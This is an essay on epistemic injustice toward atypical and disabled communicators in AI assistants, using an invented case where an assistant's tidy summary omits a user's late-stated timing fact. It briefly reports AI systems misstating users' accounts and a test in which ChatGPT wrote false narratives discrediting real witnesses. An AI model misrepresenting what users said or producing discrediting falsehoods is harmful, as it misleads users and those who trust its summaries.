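# Epistemic injustice toward disabled and atypical communicators in AI assistants

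## Atypical communication, AI assistants and the idea of epistemic injustice

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower. It happens when prejudice keeps others from believing what a person tells them, or when her society lacks the concepts she needs to make her experience understood. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the idea its standard form in 2007, with human speakers and listeners in mind. Many people now take their questions and troubles to AI assistants, which use a language model to answer in text or speech. Some of these users are atypical communicators, people who usually speak or write in ways that most listeners and systems don't expect because of disability or neurodivergence (having a mind that differs from the social norm, as in autism, ADHD or dyslexia). An assistant that discounts or misreads what they say serves them badly, but whether it also wrongs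 them as knowers is harder to settle.

In this invented example, Noreen, who is sixty-one, types six short messages to an AI assistant. She first writes that she has a new tablet for her blood pressure, then that her kettle has broken and she can't make tea. Next she says she came over dizzy in the kitchen and had to hold on to the worktop. In the fourth message, she says the doctor didn't listen, typed the whole time and put the dose up. In the fifth, she adds that the kettle was only a year old. The assistant replies to each of these with a line of sympathy. Noreen then writes, "was before though. the dizzy. before he put it up." The assistant responds with a tidy summary, saying that Noreen has started a blood pressure medicine, her dose has gone up, and she now has dizzy spells, which a higher dose can cause, so she may want to ask about going back to the lower one.

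The summary is clear and polite, but its explanation is wrong. If the dizziness came first, the higher dose did not start it, and going back to the lower dose may not address the real cause. Noreen supplied the fact that rules the explanation out, but she gave it last, after two remarks about a kettle. Researchers would call this a non-linear account, meaning a report whose facts come out of order, with digressions, or with the main point late or unstated. She has not told the assistant about any disability, and the case does not specify whether she has one.

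### Who atypical communicators are

Messages like Noreen's could come from people with quite different conditions, and each condition puts its strain on a different part of the exchange.

Many autistic people prefer to take language literally, so they can misunderstand a hint or an idiom. *Communication in Autistic Adults* (de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) adds that autistic people often ask questions to confirm that they have understood, which is polite among themselves but which non-autistic listeners often take for rudeness or a challenge to authority. Autistic people vary widely in how they communicate. In two groups of autistic adults whom researchers had followed since childhood, 35 and 46 per cent did not use phrase speech.

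The typical feature of communication in ADHD is changing topic. *Narrative and Non-Narrative Discourse Skills in ADHD Across the Lifespan* (Hill, Wells and Chen, 2025) reviewed 39 studies and found that people with ADHD gave less coherent accounts, changed subject more often, and gave unusually long or short answers. Most of those studies had children tell stories, so there is less evidence about adults.

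People who stutter repeat sounds, stretch them, or hit a block where no sound comes. They know exactly what they want to say, according to NIDCD, the US government's institute for research on deafness and communication disorders. In dysarthria, damage to the brain or nerves affects the muscles used for speech, leaving it slurred, mumbled, too fast or too quiet. *Dysarthria*, an advice page from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), offers listeners a tip that fits Noreen's case well: "Don't pretend to understand me." It suggests that listeners repeat back the part they understood, so that the speaker doesn't have to start again.

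Aphasia is a loss of language after a stroke or other brain injury. NIDCD's *Aphasia* gives the example of someone with the best-known non-fluent form, who may say "Walk dog" for "I will take the dog for a walk". Wernicke's aphasia is a fluent form in which people speak in long, complete sentences that carry little meaning, often without noticing. The idea of epistemic injustice may not apply in such cases, because a hearer who cannot recover any message has not necessarily been unfair to anyone.

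The last group uses augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which ranges from picture boards to devices that speak typed text aloud. Most AAC users communicate at 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 for typical speakers, according to *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (2025), a study of how AAC users signal that they are listening. Frisch, Wade and colleagues note in *It's Complicated* (2026) that the rate can fall to about 2 words a minute for people who must select letters with a switch or their eyes. When the device lags behind the conversation, the other participants start to see the user as less capable or as not paying attention.

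In most of these conditions, the form of a message is weak evidence of how much the person knows. For example, a speaker who stutters and blocks on the word "Tuesday" is not thereby showing doubt about the day. Hearers who judge by fluency and order will therefore make errors, mostly by underestimating what the speaker knows.

### Fricker's two kinds of injustice

Fricker set out to describe errors in one direction. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about her social identity. In *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of her book on the subject, Fricker (2007) calls the central case "identity-prejudicial credibility deficit". One of her examples comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie, but Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion: "there's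 female intuition, and then there are facts". Marge is right, and she has evidence. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* points out, Ripley has the rings that Dickie had told her he would never take off. The father may well mean to be kind, but Fricker holds that he still wrongs her.

The effect is usually subtler. Fricker observes that an accent alone can change how much a hearer trusts a speaker, and that prejudice usually lowers a speaker's credibility slightly, without anyone noticing. Sometimes that small loss is enough to stop hearers from believing a true statement they would otherwise have believed. Her chapter also discusses a stutterer, Claudius, the future emperor of Rome, who survives a series of political murders because people take him for a fool. She uses him to show that low credibility can occasionally be useful, but he illustrates equally well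 how quickly hearers form a low opinion of a speaker's mind from halting speech.

Two restrictions in Fricker's account matter a great deal for AI. The first concerns innocent error. Suppose a philosopher mistakes a specialist in medical ethics for a medic, and so gives his views on ethics too little weight. Fricker calls this bad luck rather than injustice. She would say the same if the mistake came from a careless web search, because nothing ethically bad went into the judgement. On this view, an assistant that makes a mistake about Noreen has not necessarily done her a testimonial injustice. Someone would have to show that prejudice, or something that deserves the name, caused the mistake. Fricker allows that others may count innocent errors as a weak form of testimonial injustice.

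Fricker also limits her central cases to systematic injustice, which comes from prejudices that follow a person through different parts of life, such as work, school and the courts. A panel of journal referees with a dogmatic dislike of one scientific method can treat an author unjustly too, but the damage stays local. Prejudice about disability seems likely to be systematic in this sense. Someone whose word colleagues, officials and doctors already trust less has more to lose from an assistant that does the same.

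Hermeneutical injustice arises before anyone has to decide whether to believe the speaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Fricker's definition, in which a significant part of someone's social experience stays hidden from collective understanding because prejudice has shaped the concepts people share. Post-partum depression is one of her examples. Before medicine recognised it, women who had it could not make good sense of what was happening to them or explain it to husbands or doctors. No single person is to blame for such a gap, but it harms only the patient, who goes without help, and not the doctor who lacks the concept. The two injustices can also compound when a listener takes the woman's struggle to explain herself as a further reason to doubt her.

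Neither definition mentions disability, but Reynolds and Timpe's *Disability and Social Epistemology* links it to epistemic injustice through communicative norms, the patterns of talk that a community treats as the default. Autistic people often favour a blunt "No" where others would say "I'll think about it", and neurotypical hearers (those whose minds fit the social norm) may find this rude, or suspect that a plain question is a disguised criticism. If the disability is invisible, the hearer applies the default norms without knowing to make allowances, which makes the speaker's testimony easier to discount. Reynolds and Timpe also report that some autistic people answer any suggestion outside their routine with an automatic "no" that does not reflect their settled view. Only someone who knows them well can tell when the answer has become a decision, so accepting a speaker's first answer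 does not always respect what she knows.

### The double empathy problem

If communicative norms cause part of the trouble, the trouble does not lie in the disabled speaker alone. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is himself autistic, made this argument about autism at a time when psychologists mostly explained failed conversations by the autistic person's weak grasp of other minds. *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (Milton, 2012) instead attributes these failures to a "double empathy problem", a break in mutual understanding between people who experience the world differently, which grows with the size of the difference. It is double because both parties have it. Non-autistic people also misjudge autistic people's feelings and motives, often badly. Non-autistic people find such breakdowns rare and surprising, whereas autistic people experience them every day and have had to learn the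 majority's ways to get by.

The evidence for Milton's idea is more mixed than its popularity suggests. An experiment with 72 people, published in 2020, seemed to confirm it. Each person in a chain retold a story to the next, and detail was lost faster in chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people than in chains of either group alone. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people at three sites and registered their predictions in advance. This time the mixed chains did no worse. The data favoured "no difference between the types of chain" by a factor of 125 for a factual passage and about 8 for a fictional one. Unexpectedly, the all-autistic chains lost detail from the fictional story slightly faster than the non-autistic ones. *All the workplace is a stage*, a 2026 article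 sympathetic to Milton, concedes that critics have found little support for smoother exchanges between people of the same neurotype. It explains this by arguing that neurotypical norms remain the standard even when no neurotypical person is present.

The larger experiment weakens the prediction that a mismatch by itself causes information to be lost. It also doesn't support the older view, which predicted that autistic people would pass on information poorly wherever they stood in the chain. Milton's point about where to look for the fault holds up reasonably well, and it is the part that applies to AI assistants, though only by analogy, since an assistant has no neurotype. When an exchange fails, the fault may lie in the user's messages or in the system's expectations.

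The blog essay *How Neuronormative Expectations Turn Relational Difficulties into Individual Failures* (Moore, 2026) uses an invented scene to show how such expectations reinforce themselves. An autistic man turns down a drink because he needs to be alone, and his neurotypical acquaintance takes this as a snub. When the autistic man pauses to work out what has gone wrong, the acquaintance takes the pause as proof. If Noreen says nothing after the tidy summary, her silence could similarly be mistaken for agreement.

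Any of this should be applied beyond autism with caution. *Neurodiversity as an epistemic stress test for psychotherapy and health care* describes its evidence as "autism-first" and warns that other neurodivergent people may need something quite different, such as more structure or quicker feedback.

### How an assistant gets from input to reply

The way an assistant processes speech builds in assumptions about how people talk. Speech usually goes first to a recogniser, software that turns sound into text. The recogniser often uses a stretch of silence to detect the end of a turn, so it can mistake a long block in a stutter for the speaker having finished. It then selects the words that best fit both the sound and the word sequences common in its training data. Some newer assistants feed the audio straight into the language model, but they still rely on learned patterns.

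Typed text skips this stage, although an AAC user's text may already have passed through a different language model. AAC devices predict the next letter or word, and designers hope to predict whole sentences. Frisch and colleagues caution that the predictions can be wrong and expect tired users to accept bigger ones than they otherwise would. *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* cites research that found AAC users will give up some control over wording for speed when time is short, such as when getting a joke in before the moment passes. So the words an assistant receives may be only roughly the user's own.

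The software then combines the new message with the earlier messages, the assistant's previous replies and the company's standing instructions. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model. The model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Many current models generate intermediate reasoning in the same way before the reply that the user sees.

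The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model to give high probability to the real continuations in an enormous body of text, then adjust it again to produce replies that human raters or automatic graders score well. If clear and orderly answers score well, the model learns to give them even when the input is neither clear nor orderly.

Such a system tends to handle rare patterns worse for two reasons. The first is that training reduces the average error over all the examples, and a small group hardly affects that average. Suppose a speech recogniser has a word error rate (words wrongly added, dropped or changed, divided by the number of words spoken) of 5 per cent for 99 speakers in a hundred and 40 per cent for the remaining one. If they all speak the same amount, the overall rate is 5.35 per cent. The product looks good to the developer, even though it makes two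 errors for every five words the hundredth speaker says.

The other reason is that when the input is unclear, a statistical system relies more on what usually comes next. It tends to transcribe slurred speech as common words. If a jumbled account mentions a raised dose and a dizzy spell, the system tends to put the raised dose first, because that is the order in the most common story connecting the two.

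In AAC research, Frisch and colleagues describe systems that designers optimise for a "hypothetical standard user", and *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) notes that what AAC users want to write can differ from the usual training text. The same paper describes evidence that this mismatch affects predictions. In 2011 Vertanen and Kristensson collected imagined AAC messages from crowd workers, used them to pick out similar sentences from social media, and trained a prediction model on those sentences, which improved its predictions for AAC-like text. The model was much simpler than today's and the messages were imitations, but the improvement is what one would expect from the argument from averaging.

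This does not hold in every case. Large language models are trained on a great deal of fragmentary, misspelt and rambling text, and they handle much of it well enough. Frisch and colleagues themselves report that such models improve letter and word prediction for AAC users. How badly a current assistant handles an outlier, a person whose data lie at or beyond the edge of its training examples, should be measured case by case.

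### Three ways to lose Noreen's fact

Noreen's fact about the timing could have been lost at several points between her keyboard and the summary, and the summary would look the same in each case.

The assistant may not have registered the fact. If she had been speaking, the speech recogniser could have dropped the word "before" or ended her turn at a pause. In the typed version, the words did reach the model, but it may not have used the timing when it connected the events. Asking the assistant when the dizziness began would be an imperfect test, because the question sends the model back to a message it had passed over the first time.

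Or the assistant may have misread her. "Was before though" has no stated subject, and the model could have taken it to mean that Noreen had also had dizzy spells earlier in her life, in which case the dose could still explain the recent ones. She would then be on record as saying something she did not mean. Philosophers call a misreading like this interpretative injustice when it results from the hearer's reliance on a prejudicial stereotype. An ambiguous fragment can also mislead a fair reader, who would be wise to ask what the speaker meant.

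The remaining possibility is that the assistant registered the fact and read it correctly but gave it too little weight. If asked about the timing, it would answer accurately, but its summary would still point to the dose because it gave the familiar story about side effects more weight than Noreen's word. She would then lack uptake, which requires a hearer both to understand what was said and to take it into account in what follows. This is the failure closest to Fricker's testimonial injustice. Hermeneutical injustice hardly applies, since everybody has the word "before". It would apply if the summary had restated her account in standard terms and so lost an idea that those terms could not express.

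Fricker's standard is that a hearer should match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, so "too little" means less than that evidence supports. People do misremember the order of events, and an assistant that repeated Noreen's timing and advised her to check it against the date on the prescription would not wrong her. It would be suspicious, though, if the assistant dropped the dose as an explanation when another patient wrote, in a single neat sentence, that his dizziness started before the increase, but not when Noreen reported the same timing.

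## The philosophical argument over whether a language model can deny someone credibility

Suppose the assistant did keep the dose as an explanation for Noreen but drop it for the patient with the neat sentence. Some writers would call this testimonial injustice without further argument. *Equity Bias* (2026) states flatly that AI systems commit it, and *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) applies the term to models that mistranslate or fail to recognise contributions in non-dominant languages. Fricker's narrower definition requires a credibility deficit, a prejudice about the speaker's identity, and a causal link between them. It isn't obvious that a language model can meet any of these conditions.

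### Whether a model can meet Fricker's conditions

These facts are hard to establish even about people. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez (2022) argue in *Testimonial Injustice: The Facts of the Matter* that when hearers are unaware of their own prejudice, nobody can establish any of the three facts in a single exchange.

Judging that a hearer gave a speaker too little credibility requires knowing how much the speaker deserved. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez doubt that the evidence can ever establish this. Hearers differ in how much they fear being wrong, so a very cautious hearer with no prejudice may believe a speaker less than a prejudiced hearer does. The cues people rely on are also poor. Liars, for example, hold eye contact longer than honest speakers. In one experiment, 509 people, including police officers, judges and psychiatrists, watched videotapes of ten people who were either lying or telling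 the truth about their feelings, and only the members of the US Secret Service did better than chance. A controlled comparison doesn't show how much credibility someone deserves either. If someone consistently scores women's CVs below equivalent CVs from men, the men may be getting too much credit rather than the women too little.

Likewise, the different replies to the two patients would show that the assistant gave one report less weight, but not which weight was right. This comparison is easier to make with a model than with a person, because a researcher can give the model the same report hundreds of times in different wording, and the model won't remember the earlier attempts. Measuring how much the model trusts the report is harder. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes asking the model to explain its trust in a person's report before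 it combines the evidence, though the explanation may not match what drives its answer. The paper also distinguishes distrust, where a report still counts but for less, from leaving the report out altogether. Noreen's timing is missing from the summary, which looks more like the second.

Luzzi (2023), in *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, argues that testimonial injustice does not require a credibility deficit. In his view, a hearer with two opposed prejudices that cancel out can give a speaker exactly the credibility she deserves and still do her an injustice.

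Prejudice is the harder condition for a model to meet. Fricker defines it as a judgement that resists counter-evidence because of the hearer's emotional investment. A model could resist counter-evidence because its learned associations stay largely unchanged until developers retrain it. An association between broken sentences and confusion could therefore persist however many clear-headed users write in fragments. But nobody has shown that a model has an emotional investment in thinking badly of disabled people, so a definition that requires one excludes the model.

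Some accounts of prejudice are looser. Fricker allows that people act on leftover prejudices that contradict their sincere beliefs. In *Implicit Bias, Epistemic Injustice, and Pragmatic Stereotypes*, Björkholm (2025) explains how this can happen in conversation. Two men who hold feminist views are trying to remember the title of a novel. A woman at the table tells them twice, but they ignore her until one of them offers the title as if he had remembered it himself. On Björkholm's account, people in conversation accept stereotypes by default to save time, so someone who asks for tomatoes doesn't have to say "red". Accepting a stereotype in this sense means being disposed to talk as if it were true, which doesn't require believing it. A language model could plausibly have such a disposition.

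*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) is about whether people unfairly dismiss what AI systems report about themselves, but it uses an even simpler account of denying credibility, in which a listener discounts a statement because of the category the speaker belongs to, regardless of the statement's merits. A model could do that without an inner life. But some of these discounts are reasonable, such as trusting three-year-olds less about dates, so the account still needs a way to identify the unfair ones.

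Requiring a hidden mental state is questionable for human hearers too. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez report that people's scores on the usual tests of implicit prejudice correlate poorly when they retake them weeks later. A 2019 analysis of 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, found no evidence that changes in test scores led to changes in behaviour. The parallel with models is only partial, because a human hearer may have a prejudice that nobody can detect, whereas the objection about models is that they have no such mental state.

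Noreen has not mentioned a disability, so any loss of credibility must follow from the form of her messages. Fricker discusses a similar case, in which an interviewer distrusts an honest speaker whose shyness makes them seem shifty. Shifty people usually are dishonest, so she counts this as an innocent mistake. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez reply that this is less certain if the interviewer is a white man and the speaker a Black woman, since he may apply the rule more harshly to her or be prejudiced against shy people. They also doubt that the rule is reliable. The same doubts apply to a rule that people who write in fragments are muddled witnesses. If that rule fails for people with aphasia or ADHD, and the developer never checked, the mistake looks less innocent, although the fault then lies with the developer.

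Even a model with a clear bias against fragments might have gone wrong with Noreen for another reason, such as the ambiguity of "was before though" or the frequency of stories about side effects. The cause of a person's single judgement usually can't be recovered, but researchers can change one feature of a model's input and see whether the answer changes, which makes causal claims about the model's general behaviour much easier to test. Showing that the answer depends on identity would still not prove prejudice. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* studies cases in which a model loses a person's information because developers trained it to avoid biased judgements about protected groups. Declining to assess someone can never produce an unequal assessment, so it is a safe habit for a model to learn, but the model then also loses what the person said.

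Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez retain the concept of testimonial injustice. They hold that researchers can detect recurrent patterns in how a hearer responds to a social group, and that these patterns are enough to justify preventive measures. This approach suits language models well, because researchers can measure patterns in their behaviour. But the two philosophers describe the pattern as a prejudiced hearer's tendency, so the dispute about prejudice remains.

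### The objection from agency

A more radical objection is that only agents can commit injustice. A model isn't answerable for anything, so it can malfunction but can't treat anyone unjustly. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, make a related argument about machines as speakers. They combine the widely shared view that machines are not moral agents with the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion. For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment, which others may ask the speaker to defend and which binds her to further claims and actions. On this account, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and fleeing, has not grasped what the words mean. A parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things is a reliable instrument, but it has not described anything. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs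 to the parrot's squawks. They argue that because nobody can hold a machine to its words, those words become grounds for belief only when a person vouches for them.

Sparrow and Flenady's reasoning extends fairly directly to hearers, though they do not discuss hearers as such. They hold that only moral agents can give or evaluate reasons, and that people must judge for the machine whether claims are justified. A hearer in Brandom's sense keeps track of what a speaker has committed herself to, decides whether she is entitled to it, and answers to others for that decision. If an assistant can do none of this, it assigns Noreen no level of credibility, just as a thermometer neither believes nor doubts anyone, so it can't assign her too little.

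If an assistant cannot credit anybody, it fails the patient with the neat sentence just as completely as it fails Noreen, and the argument leaves out the difference between their replies, which was what seemed unfair. Sparrow and Flenady's own solution offers a way to account for that difference. When a machine's output misleads someone, they look for the person who vouched for the machine. A company that invites the public to describe symptoms to its assistant vouches, in effect, for how the product handles those descriptions, and it can be held responsible if the product handles some people's descriptions worse than others'.

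Some philosophers reject the starting point. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, models AI systems as testifiers because they function like human testifiers in some settings, and the same reasoning would make them hearers. Sparrow and Flenady also illustrate the limits of ChatGPT by noting that it cannot stop at a red light. Driverless cars now stop at red lights, but they are no more answerable for their mistakes than ChatGPT is, so the example matters less than the argument about responsibility.

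Another reply is that testimonial injustice may not require a culpable hearer. Agarwal (2025), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Puzzle of Hearer Culpability*, asks how people can be to blame for judgements that stereotypes produce without conscious thought. He concludes that some speakers suffer testimonial injustice even when the hearer is not culpable, and proposes a definition that takes account of wider social structures. This revises Fricker, who treats blameless error as bad luck. If he is right, Noreen could have suffered an injustice even if the model was not to blame.

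### Builders, deployers and institutions

If the model can't be at fault, the people and institutions around it still can be. Mollema (2025) lists the "discriminatory automation of testimonial prejudice" among the sources of epistemic injustice in AI. On this description, people hold the prejudice and the machine spreads it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had already argued, without AI in mind, that an institution can shut out people's testimony "without anyone having to decide to do so". For example, an office that accepted complaints only through an online form with a ten-minute limit would shut out people who type slowly, even if no clerk thought badly of them.

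*Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) applies Anderson's idea to NarxCare, a US system that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. In July 2020 a hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while her condition was still precarious. As she left, she learned that some of her risk scores were very high. She knew she had never misused drugs, but the score counted for more than her word. Pozzi argues that doctors treat the score as a marker of trustworthiness, much as people in seventeenth-century England treated being a gentleman. She cites a study in which clinicians reported that they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles unless the condition was acute and verifiable. The company does not reveal how it weighs the factors behind the score, so patients and doctors cannot easily contest it, and a less biased colleague cannot correct it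 as they might correct one doctor's prejudice.

This is a convincing case of a machine taking part in testimonial injustice, but it depends on a human hearer. The doctor disbelieves Kathryn, and the score is a bad reason to do so. Noreen's exchange involves no doctor. It would be much closer to Kathryn's if the assistant's summary went into Noreen's medical record and her doctor, after reading that the dizziness followed the higher dose, discounted her when she said otherwise.

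Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, examine what models tell other people. They call it "amplified" testimonial injustice when a model magnifies and reproduces socially biased views from its training data. Their main example is a 2023 test in which researchers asked ChatGPT to write up 100 known false narratives. It wrote 80 of them when running on GPT-3.5 and all 100 on GPT-4. One text repeated the claim that the bereaved parents of the Parkland school shooting were paid actors, which discredits real witnesses. Those models are long out of date, and the researchers had asked for the falsehoods, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would discredit anyone unprompted. Kay and colleagues call it "manipulative" testimonial injustice when people deliberately steer a model into producing such material. They also include the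 related tactic of dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated, as a candidate for the US Congress did with the video of George Floyd's murder.

Neither category describes an assistant discounting the person who is using it. However, Kay and colleagues argue that in the algorithmic setting the injustice also requires a credibility excess for the algorithm, because people must believe the machine over the person it discredits. A doctor, a relative or Noreen herself could trust a confidently worded summary over what she said.

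Pozzi and De Proost (2025), in *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations*, discuss a system that does converse with the person affected. Karim was a chatbot that the start-up X2AI launched in 2016 to support Syrian refugees in Lebanon. It was a version of a chatbot for Americans with mild depression or anxiety. The company tried it on only 60 people, mostly men and boys, and it ran without supervision by trained professionals. Pozzi and De Proost apply the philosopher Christopher Hookway's idea of participatory injustice, which concerns people's exclusion from inquiry even when others accept their factual reports. In Hookway's example, a teacher willingly answers a student's requests for information but ignores a question meant as a contribution to the discussion. They think Karim's design likewise assumed that refugees were there to receive information rather than to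 help work out what was wrong.

Pozzi and De Proost attribute the prejudice to the company and its design choices, which avoids the objection that a chatbot has no prejudices. They suggest that a stereotyped view of refugees could explain how the company treated them, but their evidence is thin because they do not analyse any conversations with Karim or statements by its designers. Haste or lack of money might also explain the design choices. The idea still captures something that credibility alone misses. Noreen's last message gives both a date and a reason against blaming the dose, and an assistant could record the date accurately while ignoring the reason.

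### Interpretative injustice

All the accounts so far assume that the hearer has understood the speaker. Peet argues in *Epistemic Injustice in Utterance Interpretation* that prejudice often harms speakers earlier, when stereotypes lead hearers to misinterpret what they say. He calls this interpretative injustice. In one of his examples, Amia manages a restaurant where all the front-of-house staff are women. While discussing recruitment with her assistant manager, she says, "I need a man." A chef who already doubts that a woman can run a restaurant overhears her and concludes that she wants a man to help her do her job. He may believe she is sincere, and so give her full credibility for something she didn't say.

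Peet explains this by how people fill gaps in what they hear. Words such as "man" or "vulnerable" leave much of the speaker's meaning unspecified, so a hearer settles on the first reading that seems relevant enough, given what he assumes about the speaker's interests and intelligence. A false stereotype makes him consider the wrong reading sooner, and can even change which words he hears in a noisy room.

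Peet identifies three harms:

- **Silencing.** The speaker cannot get her knowledge across, because the hearer receives a different message.
- **Misplaced responsibility.** Others hold her to a claim she never made, and when she tries to correct it she may seem to be wriggling out of it.
- **False evidence of unreliability.** The misread claims often turn out to be implausible or untrue, so hearers acquire what look like good reasons to trust her, and people like her, less.

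Each of these could happen to Noreen if the assistant misread "was before though" as a remark about older dizzy spells. The summary would omit what she knew about the timing and say that the dizziness followed the higher dose. If she later told her doctor that the dizziness came first, she would seem to have changed her story, and anyone comparing the two versions might judge her a poor historian. This requires only that the system assign a meaning to her words and act on it, as it does when it writes a summary, whether or not a model can believe or doubt people. Peet's idea may therefore fit the case better than Fricker's.

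Giving speakers more credibility does not solve the problem if hearers still misread them. Peet imagines hearers who realise they have been distrusting a speaker, Sally, and resolve to give her more credibility. If they keep misreading her, they will now believe false things she never said, and still not learn what she knows. An assistant instructed to trust disabled users would face the same difficulty, and asking a user such as Noreen what she meant would help more.

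Peet still requires a stereotype and deliberately excludes misreadings that come from other false assumptions, although he thinks much of what he says about the harms applies to them too. His evidence about people is also weaker than he suggests. He cites an experiment in which potential investors rated identical business pitches as more logical and fact-based when men gave them, and infers that the investors understood the pitches differently. They might equally have understood the same content and trusted it less. But Peet has a good answer to the excuse that Noreen was unclear and anyone might have misread her. He argues that a prejudiced hearer who lowers an unclear speaker's chances of being understood still treats her unfairly, just as throwing away a woman's lottery ticket because of her race wrongs her even though the ticket would probably have lost.

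### Speakers whom the theories leave out

Reynolds and Timpe object to the whole debate. They argue that the familiar distinctions between kinds of epistemic injustice assume that everyone in the exchange knows the norms of conversation and can follow them, but some cognitively disabled people cannot. Reynolds and Timpe draw on the philosopher Barbara Vetter, who observes that discussions of ability tend to begin with simple examples, such as playing the piano, and then apply the lessons to quite different abilities without checking that they fit.

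The complaint affects what counts as a credibility deficit. If hearers judge how much credibility a speaker deserves by how orderly and consistent her account is, then a speaker who can't produce an orderly account deserves little by that standard, and a hearer who gives her little makes no mistake. Avoiding this result means asking what a person's way of communicating reveals about her knowledge, which may require familiarity with her in particular.

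Reynolds and Timpe discuss the philosopher Eva Kittay, who writes about caring for her disabled daughter and argues that close care can give access to another person's experience. They warn that closeness can also make a carer more likely to override or misinterpret what the person says. Similarly, an assistant that remembers earlier conversations with a user might learn that their fragmentary messages are usually accurate, or it might become quicker to impose its own interpretation on them.

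### Hummel's demand for evidence

Hummel (2026), by contrast, worries in *Privilege Under Review* that philosophers find epistemic injustice too easily. He thinks many who write about AI in health care simply presume that prejudice is at work. A tendency to discount someone's testimony, he argues, is not enough. By the framework's own standards, there must also be evidence that the discount is unwarranted and that it comes from prejudice or from another feature that defines the injustice, such as the institutional exclusion that Anderson describes. Doctors who ignore patients because they trust computers too much may be practicing bad medicine, but that alone does not amount to epistemic injustice.

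Hummel focuses most on the possibility that giving someone less credibility is correct. The philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov holds that people can suffer injustice as knowers only if they have relevant knowledge. Airline passengers have a deep interest in a safe flight, but that doesn't entitle them to a say in how to fly the plane. David Coady notes that when society has unjustly kept a group ignorant of some matter, its members are more likely to be wrong about it, so giving them little credibility may be accurate even though their ignorance is unjust. Hummel adds that people build medical AI to do better than human judgement. If a validated tool is more accurate than patients and doctors on a narrow question, preferring it to their word need not wrong them.

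Critics of AI tend to overlook Hummel's further point that even a proven epistemic injustice would not settle whether to use a system, because justice is one value among several in medical ethics. A tool that wrongs some patients as knowers might still save enough lives to be worth using. Hummel therefore asks those who allege epistemic injustice for evidence that it is present and an argument that it makes the system undesirable overall.

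He also separates choosing a medical problem from trying to solve it. Patients may have an indispensable say in whether the aim should be fewer prescriptions or less pain. Once people have settled the aim, he thinks the main question is whether the tool is more accurate than what it replaces and whether care improves.

Some of the best replies to Hummel come from his own paper. He grants that demanding evidence can itself be unjust if the only kinds accepted are those that established science already recognises. His example is fibromyalgia, in which symptoms persist although standard tests find nothing. He also accepts that NarxCare involves epistemic injustice. A study that compared one of its risk measures with a World Health Organization questionnaire found that the patients the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor general health and severe pain. This evidence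 concerns the measure's errors and their unequal distribution, and doesn't show that anyone is prejudiced. Hummel says he bases his verdict on the departure from proper levels of credibility. In practice, then, he applies a standard that is easier to meet than the one he states. A comparable finding about assistants and people who write in fragments should therefore be substantial evidence of epistemic injustice.

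Other replies concern cases where giving a speaker less credibility only looks accurate. Peet's third harm is one example, since repeated misreading creates a record of unreliability. *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* (2025) describes another form of testimonial injustice, which erodes speakers' trust in themselves. It may be hard to detect and more widespread than philosophers have acknowledged. A speaker's record of errors is therefore weaker evidence than it seems when the hearer helped to produce it.

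Another dispute is over who should bear the burden of proof. Critics told Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez that their approach requires victims to provide scientific evidence of something they can recognise from experience. The two philosophers partly concede this. Where good evidence shows a pattern across a field, as with doctors' neglect of women's pain, they think health services should act without first proving what any individual doctor was thinking. Someone in Noreen's position could not prove much about an assistant from a single conversation. The developer is much better placed to find out, because it can test the assistant on thousands of similar messages.

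Hummel's insistence on relative accuracy remains useful as long as it is applied to each claim separately. Noreen was in the kitchen when she became dizzy and the assistant was not, so she is the better source on the order of events. The assistant may well be the better source on whether her medicine can cause dizziness. It can defer to her on the first point and correct her on the second without treating her as generally reliable or unreliable.

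### Fair credence, agreement and sycophancy

Giving someone fair credence does not mean agreeing with her. Pozzi makes this explicit for doctors, who need not take patients' testimony at face value and may disregard it when they have valid reasons. A small calculation with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose that, from similar cases, the chance that Noreen's dizziness came before the higher dose is 30 per cent. Suppose also that patients say "before" 80 per cent of the time when that is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. By Bayes' rule, her report should raise the chance to

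0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent.

A hearer who takes Noreen's broken sentences as a sign of confusion might replace the 80 and 20 with 60 and 40, which gives about 39 per cent and leaves the dose as the more likely explanation. A hearer who simply agrees with her goes to 100 per cent. Only the 63 per cent reflects the evidence, and it is still low enough to give good reason to check the date on the prescription. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez would ask where the 80 comes from, and there may be no good figure for people who write like Noreen. That uncertainty is a reason to ask her a question, but it doesn't support the lower figure, which is based only on how her sentences look.

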